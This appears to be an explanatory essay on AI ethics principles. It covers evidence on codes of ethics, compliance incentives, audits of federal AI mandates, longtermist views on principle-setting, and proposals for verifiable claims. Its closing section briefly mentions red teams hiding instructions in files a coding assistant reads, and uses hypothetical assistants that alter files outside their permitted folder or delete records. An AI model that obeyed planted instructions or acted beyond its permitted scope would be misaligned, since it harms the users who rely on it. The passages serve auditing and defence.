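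Mittelstadt wanted binding accountability structures and suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as police face recognition. He also wanted more attention to the conduct of companies, since a code for individual engineers does not address their employer's business model.

### Does a code of ethics change what developers choose?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computing, intends its code of ethics to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), one of the studies Mittelstadt relied on, tested in an experiment whether it does.

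They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined being the new lead developer at a fictional company and read 11 short dilemmas, most adapted from questions on an internet forum for programmers. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. They told 78 people that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and showed them a short version of it, with a link to the full text. They told the other 90 only that the company had strong ethical standards.

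Students and professionals who had seen the code of ethics did not answer any of the 11 dilemmas significantly differently from those who had not. In one dilemma, a developer could copy the company's data to a personal hard drive to continue working at home, or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code would have taken the data home, as would six of the 56 who had not.

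In that dilemma, 47 of the 56 professionals without the code (84%) chose to stay late and three were unsure, which left little for the code to improve. The sample was also small, as the researchers acknowledged. The two groups of professionals would have had to differ by roughly 27 percentage points on a question for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. On one question about intellectual property, 35 of 49 professionals with the code (71%) chose the first option, compared with 28 of 56 without it (50%). Even that gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests, so the code may have had a moderate effect that they missed.

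The researchers had told both groups that the company took ethics seriously, so the experiment measured what a code adds to a general appeal to ethics. It also measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what a developer does when facing an angry manager. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people who had seen a code made fewer unethical choices, but others found no effect.

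McNamara and colleagues did find one difference, though they had not randomly assigned students to test it. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the story would have written the cheating software, while students who did not mention it were more willing to. A vivid example may influence people more than a general code does, or students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

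In a statement published by NC State (2018), Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, called it "admirable" that the ACM keeps its code up to date and asked what the profession could do instead to promote ethical behaviour. The experiment is fair evidence that a page of principles gives individual developers little guidance.

The experiment has almost no bearing on principles as a basis for law. In Europe, the OECD's definition of an AI system takes effect through a statute, which companies must obey even if no developer has ever read the OECD's text. To test this use of principles in the same way, researchers would have to give an agreed set of principles to some legislators and not to others, then wait several years to compare the laws they wrote, since the EU's principles took five years to become a statute.

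### Why a firm might ignore a guideline it agrees with

Even if every bank agreed on what fairness requires and wanted all banks to comply, they might not comply, because following guidelines can be a social dilemma. In a social dilemma, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all would do better if everyone cooperated than if no one did.

Imagine five banks and a guideline on fair lending. Following it costs a bank £3 million a year in extra checks and lost business. Each bank that follows it also increases public trust in automated lending, and that increase is worth £10 million a year to the industry. The five banks share this benefit equally, so each gets £2 million, even if it ignores the guideline.

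| | The other four banks follow it | The other four banks ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| This bank follows it | £10m − £3m = £7m | £2m − £3m = −£1m |
| This bank ignores it | £8m | £0 |

In both columns, the bank is £1 million better off ignoring the guideline. All five banks can work this out, so they all ignore it and get nothing, although each would have had £7 million if all had complied. This can happen without cynical managers. A bank whose managers care about fairness pays the £3 million while its competitors don't, and may lose ground to them over time.

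Enforcement solves the problem if the penalty is large enough. A bank that gains £1 million by ignoring the guideline would do better to comply if it faced a 10% chance of a £15 million fine, which would cost it £1.5 million on average. The average fine doesn't have to cover the whole cost of compliance, because the bank already gets part of the benefit of complying.

If there were only two banks, each would get £5 million of the benefit from its own compliance, more than the £3 million cost, and both would comply without a fine. An industry with a few large firms may therefore keep to a guideline that one with many firms would abandon. Customers who can see which banks comply may also reward them, and firms that deal with each other for years can retaliate against one that cheats.

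All of this requires people to be able to tell who is complying. When a guideline calls only for "fairness", every bank can claim to comply at almost no cost, and customers and competitors have no standard to check the claim against. The public then has no more reason to trust automated lending than before, so the £10 million never appears. This resembles what critics call ethics washing, though it can happen without any intent to mislead. Mittelstadt similarly wrote that signing a code without clear, enforceable duties costs developers nothing but can improve their reputation at once.

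The model explains why companies might not follow a guideline, but it does not show that their actual failures had that cause. The bank in the lending example might fail because its engineers don't know which kind of equality to aim for, and in that case a fine would not help.

### The reply that principles were a first step

Defenders of principles can answer most of these criticisms by saying that nobody meant principles to be enough on their own. Whittlestone and colleagues called agreement on principles "only a starting point", and noted that even the strongest advocates of principles in medical ethics think that people must make them specific before using them. On this view, the OECD principles don't need to tell a bank how to lend, because more specific rules can do that.

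The reply works only if someone takes the next step, and when principles are published it can be impossible to tell whether they will lead to that step or delay it. Stephen Cave, one of the four Cambridge researchers, addressed this problem in the Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of 'principles'*, which announced a longer report by the same group. He said that to a significant degree principles were postponing ethical debate, and that they risked distracting people from measures "with real bite, like regulation".

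One way to tell them apart is to check whether a document names the later law, budget, agency rule or contract that will enforce its commitments. Gaikwad and colleagues at the University of North Carolina do this for each commitment in government plans, and also ask who has to act and by when. They applied these questions to 49 documents from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council.

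North Carolina's 2026 plan for AI does well on the first question, since every recommendation has an owner and a date. But people affected by the state's own AI systems still have little to rely on. The state's framework for responsible use directs agencies to notify people who may be affected by AI, but it also says that it creates no enforceable right. An agency that sends no notice fails in a duty to the state, but the person it should have notified can't use the framework to demand anything.

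To apply the same test to the principles of 2016–2019, one would look for a named next step in each document. Other researchers wanted to take that step themselves by replacing general principles with claims that outsiders could check.

### Binding rules that governments did not visibly carry out

Criticism of principles usually assumes that binding rules would do better. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a striking figure against this assumption. According to a review of public records, researchers could verify that the US government had carried out fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. The review is Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, a Stanford study of three measures that all had the force of law:

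- the 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI
- the 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in the federal government, which set out nine principles for agencies to follow
- the AI in Government Act of 2020.

The researchers read the three texts line by line and listed every action that an official "shall" take, such as publishing a report within 90 days. Between late October and mid-November 2022 they searched government websites and other public sources for evidence of each action. When a requirement was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

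They report that agencies had implemented 11 requirements (27%) and missed seven (16%). They could not confirm whether the other 26 (58%) had been implemented. These counts add up to 44, but the percentages and the separate figures for each law fit a total of 45, with 12 implemented, so the 11 is probably an error. The columns of their summary table also appear to be in the wrong order, with the share implemented under the heading for requirements not implemented.

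With these corrections, agencies had verifiably carried out about a quarter of the requirements and missed about a sixth, and the status of the rest is unknown. "Fewer than 40%" is true, but readers may take it to mean that agencies ignored the other 60%. The researchers relied on public information, and an agency may have met a requirement without publishing anything. They also gave every requirement equal weight, from a minor report to a government-wide policy on buying AI.

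Their checks on individual agencies are more damaging, because the law required these agencies to publish something. Only five of 41 agencies that probably had to post a plan for regulating AI had done so, and the Department of Energy had written "None" in every section of its plan. The 2020 order also told agencies to publish a list of the ways they used AI. Some agencies may have had nothing to list, so the researchers checked 49 agencies and sub-agencies that an earlier study had found using AI, and found that 23 had not published a list. The customs agency left its face-recognition system at the border off its list, even though it had a public website about the system.

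Lawrence and colleagues blame unclear wording as well as a shortage of staff, expertise and leadership. The orders did not specify which agencies had to comply, and they defined AI so broadly that officials could not easily tell which systems counted. Binding rules can therefore be as vague as principles, and agencies that had to guess what a rule meant faced the same problem as the engineers at the bank. Lawrence and colleagues recommend clearer mandates, more money for technical staff, and senior officials who take the requirements seriously. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), a later Stanford study of newer federal mandates, also emphasises the need for senior leadership.

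The study is evidence that passing a rule doesn't close the gap by itself, but the comparison with principles is limited. These laws told the government to regulate itself, and agencies weren't fined for missing deadlines. Companies can be fined under the AI Act, so they have much more reason to comply. Lawrence and colleagues also acknowledge that agencies may miss deadlines just as often in other fields, but they lacked comparable studies to test this.

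Binding rules can also be withdrawn. According to Gaikwad and colleagues, the US government in 2024 required agencies to notify people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out, but its replacement rules of April 2025 dropped both requirements while keeping the duty to maintain lists of AI systems.

Still, the Stanford researchers could measure the gap only because the laws required specific things of specific agencies. Nobody could similarly count the companies that had failed to make AI "benefit society", because that principle required nothing specific. Since the researchers released their first findings in December 2022, at least eight departments and agencies have published a list or explained that they had nothing to list, perhaps because the study had embarrassed them.

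## What AI safety and longtermist researchers thought of principle-setting

The AI safety community can only have turned away from principles if it once relied on them. Several of its organisations published well-known lists of principles, but this could have been a sideline. If principles had been the community's favoured approach, researchers would have put them near the top of their agendas, funders would have paid for work on them, and experienced people would have told newcomers to work on them.

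### Whether principles were ever the favoured lever

In 2017, the year of the Asilomar conference, Allan Dafoe spoke at EA Global, a conference for effective altruists (people who try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good). Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale who also worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, suggested articulating principles of good governance as one of many ways to help with AI. He wanted to find principles that different communities could accept and then "formalize and institutionalize them to make sure they stick". His other suggestions included mathematical models of technology races, measurements of different countries' AI capabilities, surveys of the public and of elites, and safety standards.

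*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda for the field, has 37 pages of research questions, of which 19 concern the technology, 14 concern politics and four concern what Dafoe called ideal governance, which includes values and principles. The Asilomar list appears in a footnote, as a statement of "some broadly appealing principles". Dafoe described ideal governance as the least developed part both of the document and of the community's work, but he also expected its findings to be crucial for advising companies and governments. His description suggests that principles were not the community's main work in 2018, when the wave of principle-setting was at its height.

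The grant records point the same way but are less complete. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, listed the 37 grants the foundation made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly in the hope of influencing AI governance. None is labelled as paying for principles, but the list mostly gives the recipients, not how they used the money. Four grants went to the Future of Life Institute and one to OpenAI, both of which published principles. Muehlhauser guessed that less than 35% of each grant to the institute supported governance work of any kind. The foundation may therefore have paid for some of the work on the institute's Asilomar principles without ever choosing principles as a way to influence AI governance.

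Muehlhauser also gave nine examples of work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI. They include studies of how rivals could cooperate, data on semiconductor supply chains, seminars for congressional staff and career advice, but no principles documents. He wrote this in 2020 and may have thought more highly of principles in 2017, so Dafoe's talk and agenda are stronger evidence of earlier views.

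Principles were probably never the AI safety community's preferred approach, although they may have been the Future of Life Institute's. The institute collected signatures for its Asilomar list for years and publicised California's endorsement of it. The few members of the community who helped write principles included the physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, co-founders of the institute, who worked on the Asilomar list; the OpenAI leaders who issued the company's Charter; and Jaan Tallinn, who sat on the European Union's expert group. Most of their colleagues disagreed with them about what principles were for, or whether anyone should be pushing for them yet.

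### Principles as one part of a design problem

Dafoe opened his agenda with a scenario in which a leading laboratory concludes that, with a big push, it could develop superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, persuasion or AI research within 6 to 24 months. The laboratory, governments and the public all need advice on what to do next. The laboratory could not work out from a principle such as "AI should benefit all of humanity" whether to inform its government, share its safety methods with rivals or slow down.

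Dafoe compared the research needed to planning a new city. Studying what AI systems will be able to do is like finding out how strong steel is and what it costs. Studying AI politics is like learning what the developers, residents and businesses want and how they might harm one another. Ideal governance is like the master plan. It concerns what people would build if they could cooperate well enough, and in Dafoe's agenda it covers institutions as well as values.

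One of Dafoe's reasons for drawing up the plan early is also a good argument for agreeing on principles early. Nobody yet knows who will profit most from advanced AI. If ten countries each had a 10% chance of winning $10 trillion from it, and an extra dollar mattered less to a country the richer it became, each should prefer a certain $1 trillion, and all ten would have a reason to sign a sharing agreement. Once one of them had won, it would no longer have that reason. Dafoe therefore thought it might be possible to secure commitments today that would be out of reach later. He wrote of institutionalising them, which matters because the winner would gain $9 trillion by ignoring a mere statement of intent.

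He was less hopeful about general statements as a way to stop countries from racing to build dangerous systems. He ordered the possible remedies by how explicit they are, from norms through soft-law agreements and treaties to institutions, and observed that international cooperation often begins with norms and ends with institutions. Principles fit at the start of this sequence. But he conjectured that cooperation is more likely when the parties agree on what counts as compliance and when others can verify it easily, publicly and quickly. A principle like "avoid an arms race" leaves compliance undefined and hard to verify.

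The remedy he considered "almost certainly worth pursuing" was an international agency that sets safety standards, because everyone would then know what counted as compliance. He described three stronger models:

- an agency that also verifies compliance and authorises states to punish a breach, as the World Trade Organization does
- an agency strong enough to enforce the rules itself
- an agency that builds the most dangerous AI itself and has a monopoly on it, as American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

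In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a chapter first drafted in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) tried to address values without arguing for or assuming any one ideology. They called their method a vector field approach, after the mathematical object that attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Each point is a political position, and its arrow shows the direction in which superintelligence should move someone who holds that position.

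Let *X* be the emphasis a person now puts on some goal, such as economic equality, and let *Y* be the special circumstances superintelligence would bring. The person should then put the emphasis *f*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*X*) on that goal. Suppose a libertarian rates equality at 2 out of 10 and a socialist rates it at 8. If the new circumstances add 1 to everyone's rating, the two move to 3 and 9. They disagree as much as before, but both have a reason to support a slightly more egalitarian policy than the one they favoured. The method depends on finding such patterns, because if the circumstances pushed every ideology in its own direction, *f* would only list a separate result for each one.

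Bostrom and colleagues found patterns that support 12 desiderata, or desirable features of policy, under the headings of efficiency, allocation, population and process. Two of them show how the argument goes:

- **Universal benefit.** Superintelligence would expose everyone to risk, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. Anyone who cares about fairness at all should think that she is owed a share of the gains.
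- **Epsilon-magnanimity.** Epsilon is a mathematician's symbol for a tiny quantity. If the world economy grew to about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its size in 2017, then 5% of it would pay every living person $40,000 a year. At that level of wealth, it matters less how generous the rich are than that their generosity isn't zero.

The Asilomar principles on shared benefit and prosperity make a similar recommendation but give no reasons for it. Readers can check an argument and see when its conclusion would no longer apply. For example, if superintelligence didn't endanger bystanders, the case for compensating them would disappear.

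Nobody had to sign the chapter, so it could include ideas that would have struggled to win 90% support at a conference. Its desideratum of "conditional stabilization" holds that if the alternative is catastrophe, someone should be able to impose drastic measures, perhaps intensive global surveillance or a single world authority. It also suggests that people might have to rethink the value of consent if an AI system could talk almost anyone into anything. Like the principles, though, the chapter makes no concrete proposals and leaves them to later research. A government that accepted all 12 desiderata would still have to choose between, for example, deciding quickly and consulting widely.

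By September 2020 Dafoe was putting even less weight on written answers. In *AI Governance*, an essay that shares its main title with his agenda, Dafoe (2020) estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research comes from things other than the written product, such as expertise, networks, trained people and credibility. He predicted that any plan for the international control of AI written many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail", though the planners would still learn a great deal. His example was the attempt to control nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946, which depended on personalities, technical details and quarrels over Eastern Europe that nobody could have planned for in 1913, when H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs.

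Dafoe did not mention principle-setting in the main text of that essay, but his reasoning applies to it. If most of the value of governance research lies in its by-products, the Asilomar conference may have mattered more for the acquaintances people made there than for the 23 principles it produced. He also argued that many harms from technology are structural, meaning that they result from how firms, states and markets interact, with no one person or group at fault. Suburban sprawl followed from the combustion engine, but a code of ethics for car makers would hardly have prevented it. Most principle documents address developers and users, so they have little to offer on such harms.

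### Common ground with researchers on present harms

Some members of the AI safety community thought it should work with people who studied the harms AI was already causing. Researchers often divided the field into a "near-term" camp, which worked on discrimination, surveillance and unsafe products, and a "long-term" camp, which worked on advanced AI and catastrophe. In 2018, Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, wrote about reconciling the two camps. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge called for connecting the two camps' concerns.

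In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate matters: how capable the AI systems are, how far ahead their impacts reach, how certain those impacts are, and how extreme they are. For example, face recognition is an existing technology, but if it keeps a dictatorship in power for a century, its impact is very long-term. Views on each matter lie on a spectrum, so two researchers in opposite camps may agree on three of the four.

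*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) made the fullest case for cooperation between the two camps. Charlotte Stix coordinated the European Commission's expert group while she and Maas were writing the paper, though she did not use information from that work. The camps had clashed within the group, where two academics threatened to withdraw if the guidelines kept a section on long-term risks.

Stix and Maas thought the practical differences between the camps were exaggerated. They argued that present harms matter even to people who expect much larger changes to swamp them, because those harms can leave a society less able to cope with the changes. Many of today's policies will also still be in force when advanced AI arrives, so they matter even to people who think it is too early to make policy for it. Stix and Maas acknowledged that their map of the disagreements was only a sketch, which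 interviews or opinion surveys could improve.

As a remedy, Stix and Maas propose the incompletely theorized agreement, a device from constitutional law in which people agree on what to do while leaving aside their disagreement about why. It suits urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute is hard to settle. They cite as an example the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments with very different philosophies agreed on in 1948.

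One researcher may fear that criminals will use a new language model for fraud, while another fears that the habit of publishing everything will one day give everyone access to a far more dangerous system. Both can support a rule that laboratories test each model for misuse before publishing it, even if neither persuades the other.

Stix and Maas saw room for such agreements in four areas: norms for publishing research that people could misuse, limits on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and protection of citizens from covert manipulation. They expected lawmakers to listen more to a community with one coherent proposal than to what looked like rival interest groups. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems, for example, agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the treaty of 1972, whereas a public quarrel among nanotechnologists in 2003 reduced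 their subject to a caricature. The paper's three historical examples were picked to illustrate the point and can't establish it, but the missile case does show that Stix and Maas had in mind agreement on a specific policy.

They also describe ways such an agreement can fail. It can be brittle, because the parties never explored where their agreement ends. If a model passes the misuse tests, the first researcher will want to publish it, while the second may still object. It can also be premature, because two groups that quickly settle on one policy may miss a better one they would have found by arguing longer.

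The remaining danger is that the parties agree on the wrong thing. Stix and Maas contrast a certification scheme that names its safety tests, which is a policy, with "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which is a vague principle of a kind already common. They call agreement that stops at such principles a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario". The parties have stopped discussing their disagreements, which is the drawback of the device, and they still have no policy.

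The Asilomar list comes close to an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same measure even though they disagree about questions such as superintelligence. But Dan Weld and Roman Yampolskiy signed the same sentence on the limits of AI and drew opposite conclusions about what to do.

Still, the Universal Declaration is an awkward example for Stix and Maas, because it was itself a list of principles that bound nobody when governments adopted it. European governments signed a binding convention in 1950 to enforce some of the rights in it, and in 1966 the United Nations adopted two covenants that bind the states that ratify them. The Declaration was a useful beginning because governments followed it up. The worst-of-both-worlds scenario fairly describes principles that nobody follows up, and in 2021 it was too early to know which of the AI documents those would be.

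### Doubt that anyone knew which levers would help

Muehlhauser had a more fundamental objection, which was not specific to principles. Open Philanthropy was looking for intermediate goals, things achievable now that would make a good long-run outcome from AI more likely. In 2020 he reported that it was hard to find any that clearly qualified. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might increase it by shifting AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress might make politics less zero-sum, or it might leave less time to solve safety problems.

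He called this sign uncertainty, because it was unclear whether the effect was positive or negative. A footnote gives the arithmetic for two hypothetical grants of $1 million.

| | Chance of no effect | Chance of +100 units of benefit | Chance of −100 units | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grant | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Second grant | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |

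Both grants have the same chance of doing great good, but the second is worth only half as much because it also has half that chance of doing great harm. In general, if a project could do either *B* units of good or *B* units of harm, its expected benefit is *B* × (chance of good − chance of harm).

The formula can be applied to a new list of principles. Suppose the list has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of good, by giving legislators text they can use, and a 15% chance of doing equal harm, by persuading them that they needn't legislate. Its expected benefit is five units. At a cost of $50,000, that would be $10,000 a unit, which is better value than either of Muehlhauser's grants because principles are cheap to produce. But if the chance of harm is really 25%, the expected benefit is minus five units, however little the list costs. Hardly anyone could claim to know these probabilities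 to within ten percentage points.

In 2021 Muehlhauser wrote a more candid post in a personal capacity, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. He described three bottlenecks that kept the foundation from spending money in this area as fast as it wanted to:

1. There were very few longtermists, and fewer still with the right skills for AI governance. He put the worldwide total at a few thousand, on the basis of surveys of effective altruists.
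2. Nobody knew which intermediate goals were worth pursuing, or even which would do more good than harm.
3. It was hard to define research projects that would answer that question if the people doing the research weren't longtermists themselves.

Each bottleneck makes the others worse. If the foundation had known which goals to pursue, it could have paid anyone competent to pursue them, longtermist or not, and the shortage of longtermists would have mattered much less. Finding those goals required research, but the third bottleneck made that research hard to hand to outsiders, and the shortage of longtermists left few insiders to do it.

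After hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, Muehlhauser reported "very little consensus on which intermediate goals are net-positive to pursue". The veterans did not agree on whether faster or slower progress would be safer, or on the most likely route to catastrophe. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because the field had more veterans.

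This is one person's impression of conversations with people he knew, and he did not say how many held each view. But he was unusually well placed to form an impression, and he had no obvious motive to exaggerate, since the admission reflected poorly on a field he was paid to build. He still named a few goals that the foundation considered clearly worth pursuing, such as some lines of technical safety research and greater awareness of how hard it is to be confident that a complex AI system is safe.

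If Muehlhauser was right, Stix and Maas's plan faced a difficulty among longtermists. The plan sets aside disagreement about reasons so that people can act on a policy they all support. But two longtermists who disagree about whether regulation makes catastrophe more or less likely have the same reasons and ultimate goal, and disagree about the policy itself.

Because of this uncertainty, he advised newcomers to build skills and credibility so that they could be useful in what he called an "AI crunch time", a period of one to twenty years in which people would make the most important decisions. He guessed that it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060, if it came this century, and that these decisions would fall to officials in a few countries, technology companies with huge computing resources and perhaps some chip makers. He recommended careers in government and research that might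 clarify the goals. He also sketched 17 possible layers of protection for dangerous AI projects, including secure hardware, background checks and whistleblowing procedures, but did not suggest writing principles.

### The charge that longtermists drew attention from present harms

Beyond objecting to the documents, critics of longtermism argue that longtermists rank present harms low and that, because lawmakers, journalists and funders have limited attention, any attention longtermists gain is taken from the victims of existing systems. Blue and Hogan made a version of this argument against the Asilomar principles, and Weld, who signed them, had a similar worry.

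Longtermists ranked present harms lower, and some of them explained why in public. In his 2017 talk, Dafoe pointed out that small wars are the most common but the two world wars account for most of the deaths, so anyone who wants to save lives should study the big ones. He then extended the argument to extinction. If a billion people could live on Earth at a time for a billion years, the future would contain about 10,000 trillion lives of a hundred years each. An action that lowered the risk of extinction by one part in ten trillion would then save a thousand lives on average.

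By that arithmetic, almost any present injustice looks small next to a slight change in the risk of extinction. Dafoe warned his audience not to take the figures too seriously, but even someone who discounts them a thousandfold has a strong reason to work on preventing catastrophe first. A person who lost a job to a faulty algorithm could fairly conclude that this reasoning gives them little weight.

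It is less clear that anyone else lost out as a result. The grants came from money that Open Philanthropy had set aside for longtermist causes, so without AI governance it would probably have gone to another of them, such as preventing pandemics. Muehlhauser also wrote that, as far as he knew, the vast majority of his governance grants had supported people who weren't longtermists. That only partly answers the charge, because many of the recipients on his list were national-security think tanks. The recipient best known for defending civil liberties is the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which received a grant in 2016.

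Attention differs from money because a legislature has only so many hours for AI. Stix and Maas themselves feared that rival groups would treat policymakers' attention as fixed and fight over it. Longtermists can reply that they were always few and that hardly any of the principle documents were mainly about long-term dangers. But a small group can have great influence if it includes the heads of the leading laboratories, as the guest list at Asilomar did.

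Near-term and long-term concerns overlap. Dafoe told his audience that long-term problems often look like near-term ones "magnified a hundred-fold", and that the best place to act on them is often in the near term. In his 2020 essay he urged longtermists to take ordinary scenarios more seriously, including surveillance, inequality and job loss. A law that limits a government's power to monitor its citizens helps dissidents now and makes a permanent AI-supported dictatorship less likely.

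The overlap covers some harms much better than others. Stix and Maas suggested research on whether companies fix biased products after critics name them, but none of their four areas for joint policy is discrimination in lending, hiring or policing. A longtermist who fears manipulation or autonomous weapons has their own reasons to help campaigners against them. A longtermist reason to care whether a bank's model approves creditworthy applicants at the same rate in every group is much harder to find, so the people it turns down can expect the least help from this alliance.

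## From principles to claims that outsiders can check

Stix and Maas hoped that researchers on present harms and researchers on catastrophic risk could agree on specific policies. Stix had already taken part in one such attempt, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), which proposed ways for outsiders to check developers' claims about the fairness, privacy, safety and security of their systems. Someone denied a loan by a bank's model could use the same methods as someone who fears that a model will escape human control.

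The project began with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, the same month that the EU's expert group published its guidelines. The 35 listed attendees came from universities, AI laboratories and civil society groups. They set out to discuss trust in AI development broadly, but the lead authors later narrowed the subject to claims that people can check, partly because reviewers' comments had made them wary of overreaching. They conceded that fewer than a third of the participants were women, and that people of colour and people from low-income communities were underrepresented.

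The 59 authors listed 30 affiliations. Three of the five lead authors worked at OpenAI for at least part of the project, and the other two at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The rest included staff of Google, Intel, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Partnership on AI. Several of these critics therefore worked for organisations that had published principles of their own. They made three complaints:

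1. Principles do not bind anyone.
2. It is often unclear how to turn a principle into action.
3. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer's conduct matches its principles, so they can't hold it to account.

Other critics had already made the first two complaints, and the report is mainly about the third. As with the five banks and their fairness guideline, customers can't reward a company for keeping a promise they can't check. A company that can't check on its competitors also has a reason to cut corners, because they might be doing so.

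Brundage and colleagues compared this with air travel. Passengers trust aircraft because of inspections, laws and institutions, not because of manufacturers' publicity about safety, although the report acknowledges in a footnote that recent crashes had shown that even these safeguards can fail. Brundage and colleagues still saw a use for principles, because a developer that publishes one has accepted a standard by which others can judge it.

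### From "our systems are safe" to a claim with evidence

A verifiable claim is a falsifiable statement for which people can offer evidence and arguments that bear on how likely it is to be true. The evidence rarely amounts to proof. The report organises it using a scheme called claims, arguments and evidence, which engineers use for nuclear plants and aircraft. A claim usually rests on narrower subclaims, the evidence consists of things like test results and design records, and the arguments explain why the evidence supports the claim. Anything asserted without support counts as an assumption.

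Suppose a made-up company sells Harbour 2, a coding assistant that edits files on customers' computers, and promises that "our systems are safe". No test could refute this, because the company can always reply that a particular failure had nothing to do with safety. It could instead claim:

"With its standard settings, the version of Harbour 2 released on 1 March changes files outside the customer's chosen folder in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks."

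A tester can run Harbour 2 on many tasks and count the failures. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure would be 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 5%, so such a result would be fairly strong evidence for the claim that the rate is lower. One failure would weaken that evidence considerably, because at a rate of 1 in 1,000 the chance of at most one failure in 3,000 tasks is about 20%. The tester would then need a total of about 4,750 tasks with only that one failure to get back to 5%.

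The result supports the claim only if three subclaims are true.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Who inspects it |
|---|---|---|
| The test tasks resemble customers' work | A random sample of last month's real tasks | An outside auditor, who draws the sample and keeps it confidential |
| The log records every file that Harbour 2 changes | A trial in which a tester makes 50 forbidden changes on purpose and looks for them in the log | A security specialist on the auditor's staff |
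| Customers get the version that passed | A digital fingerprint of the tested model, and another of the model on the company's servers | The auditor, or the customer's own software |

The last check can use remote attestation, in which a computer uses a secret key to sign a measurement of the program it is running, so that someone elsewhere can confirm which version is running.

A true claim may still describe an unacceptable product. If customers give Harbour 2 a million tasks a day, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 allows almost 1,000 stray changes a day, and someone has to decide whether that is too many. The claim is also much narrower than the promise it replaced, since it doesn't cover criminals who use Harbour 2 to write malicious software. Brundage and colleagues conceded that this is a general difficulty, because narrow properties are easier to check but people usually care more about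 broad ones. If the company added a claim about malicious software and a dozen others, customers would know far more, but they still wouldn't know that the system was safe.

### The ten recommendations

The report sorts its methods by whether they work through institutions, software or hardware, and makes ten recommendations.

| Recommendation | Who should act | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
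| **Institutions** | | |
| 1. Set up a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits | Developers, civil society and policymakers | Whether confidential records support a developer's claims |
| 2. Run red team exercises and share the methods | Developers | How hard a developer has looked for weaknesses |
| 3. Try paying people who find bias or safety flaws | Developers | Which flaws the developer's staff missed |
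| 4. Share more information about AI incidents | Developers | What has already gone wrong |
| **Software** | | |
| 5. Write audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses | Standards bodies, with academia and industry | What happened while people built and ran a system |
| 6. Support research on interpretability, meaning how a model reaches its outputs | Developers and funders | Why a model turned down a particular applicant |
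| 7. Build and share tools for training models without exposing personal data | Developers | Whether the data stay private |
| **Hardware** | | |
| 8. Develop security features for AI chips | Industry and academia | Whether anyone could have copied a model or its data |
| 9. Measure one project's computing power in great detail | One or more AI laboratories | How much computing a project really used |
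| 10. Pay for more computing power for academics | Governments | Whether a company's results hold up when others repeat the work |

A developer has good reasons to keep trade secrets and personal data private, but it can use the same reasons to avoid scrutiny. A third-party auditor can see the confidential material and tell the public only whether it supports the developer's claim. The auditor might be a government body with the power to punish, or a private firm. The report also mentions a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the outcome it wants and private bodies compete to design the oversight. For Harbour 2, a government might demand fewer than 1 stray change in 10,000 tasks and let several firms certify the result. Developers would be tempted to hire the most lenient firm, so the government would have to check the certifiers too.

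**Red teaming.** A red team looks for flaws by thinking and acting like an attacker. The 3,000 ordinary tasks show how often Harbour 2 goes wrong by accident, but they give almost no evidence of what happens when someone hides an instruction in a file it will read, which a red team would try. If the team found no weakness, outsiders would still need to know how skilled it was and how long it tried. Brundage and colleagues wanted specialists from different organisations to form a community, which would give small firms access to expertise they couldn't afford alone. They also saw a risk that everyone would adopt the same methods and share the same blind spots.

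**Incident sharing.** An AI incident is undesired or unexpected behaviour that causes or could cause harm. Developers have a reason not to report incidents, because a report embarrasses the developer that makes it while all its competitors can learn from it. The suggested remedy is a neutral organisation that collects reports in confidence and removes the developers' names. Anonymity makes developers more willing to report, but a customer who reads that "a coding assistant" deleted a hospital's records can't tell which one to avoid. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, since a company may report many incidents because it is careless or because it is honest about them.

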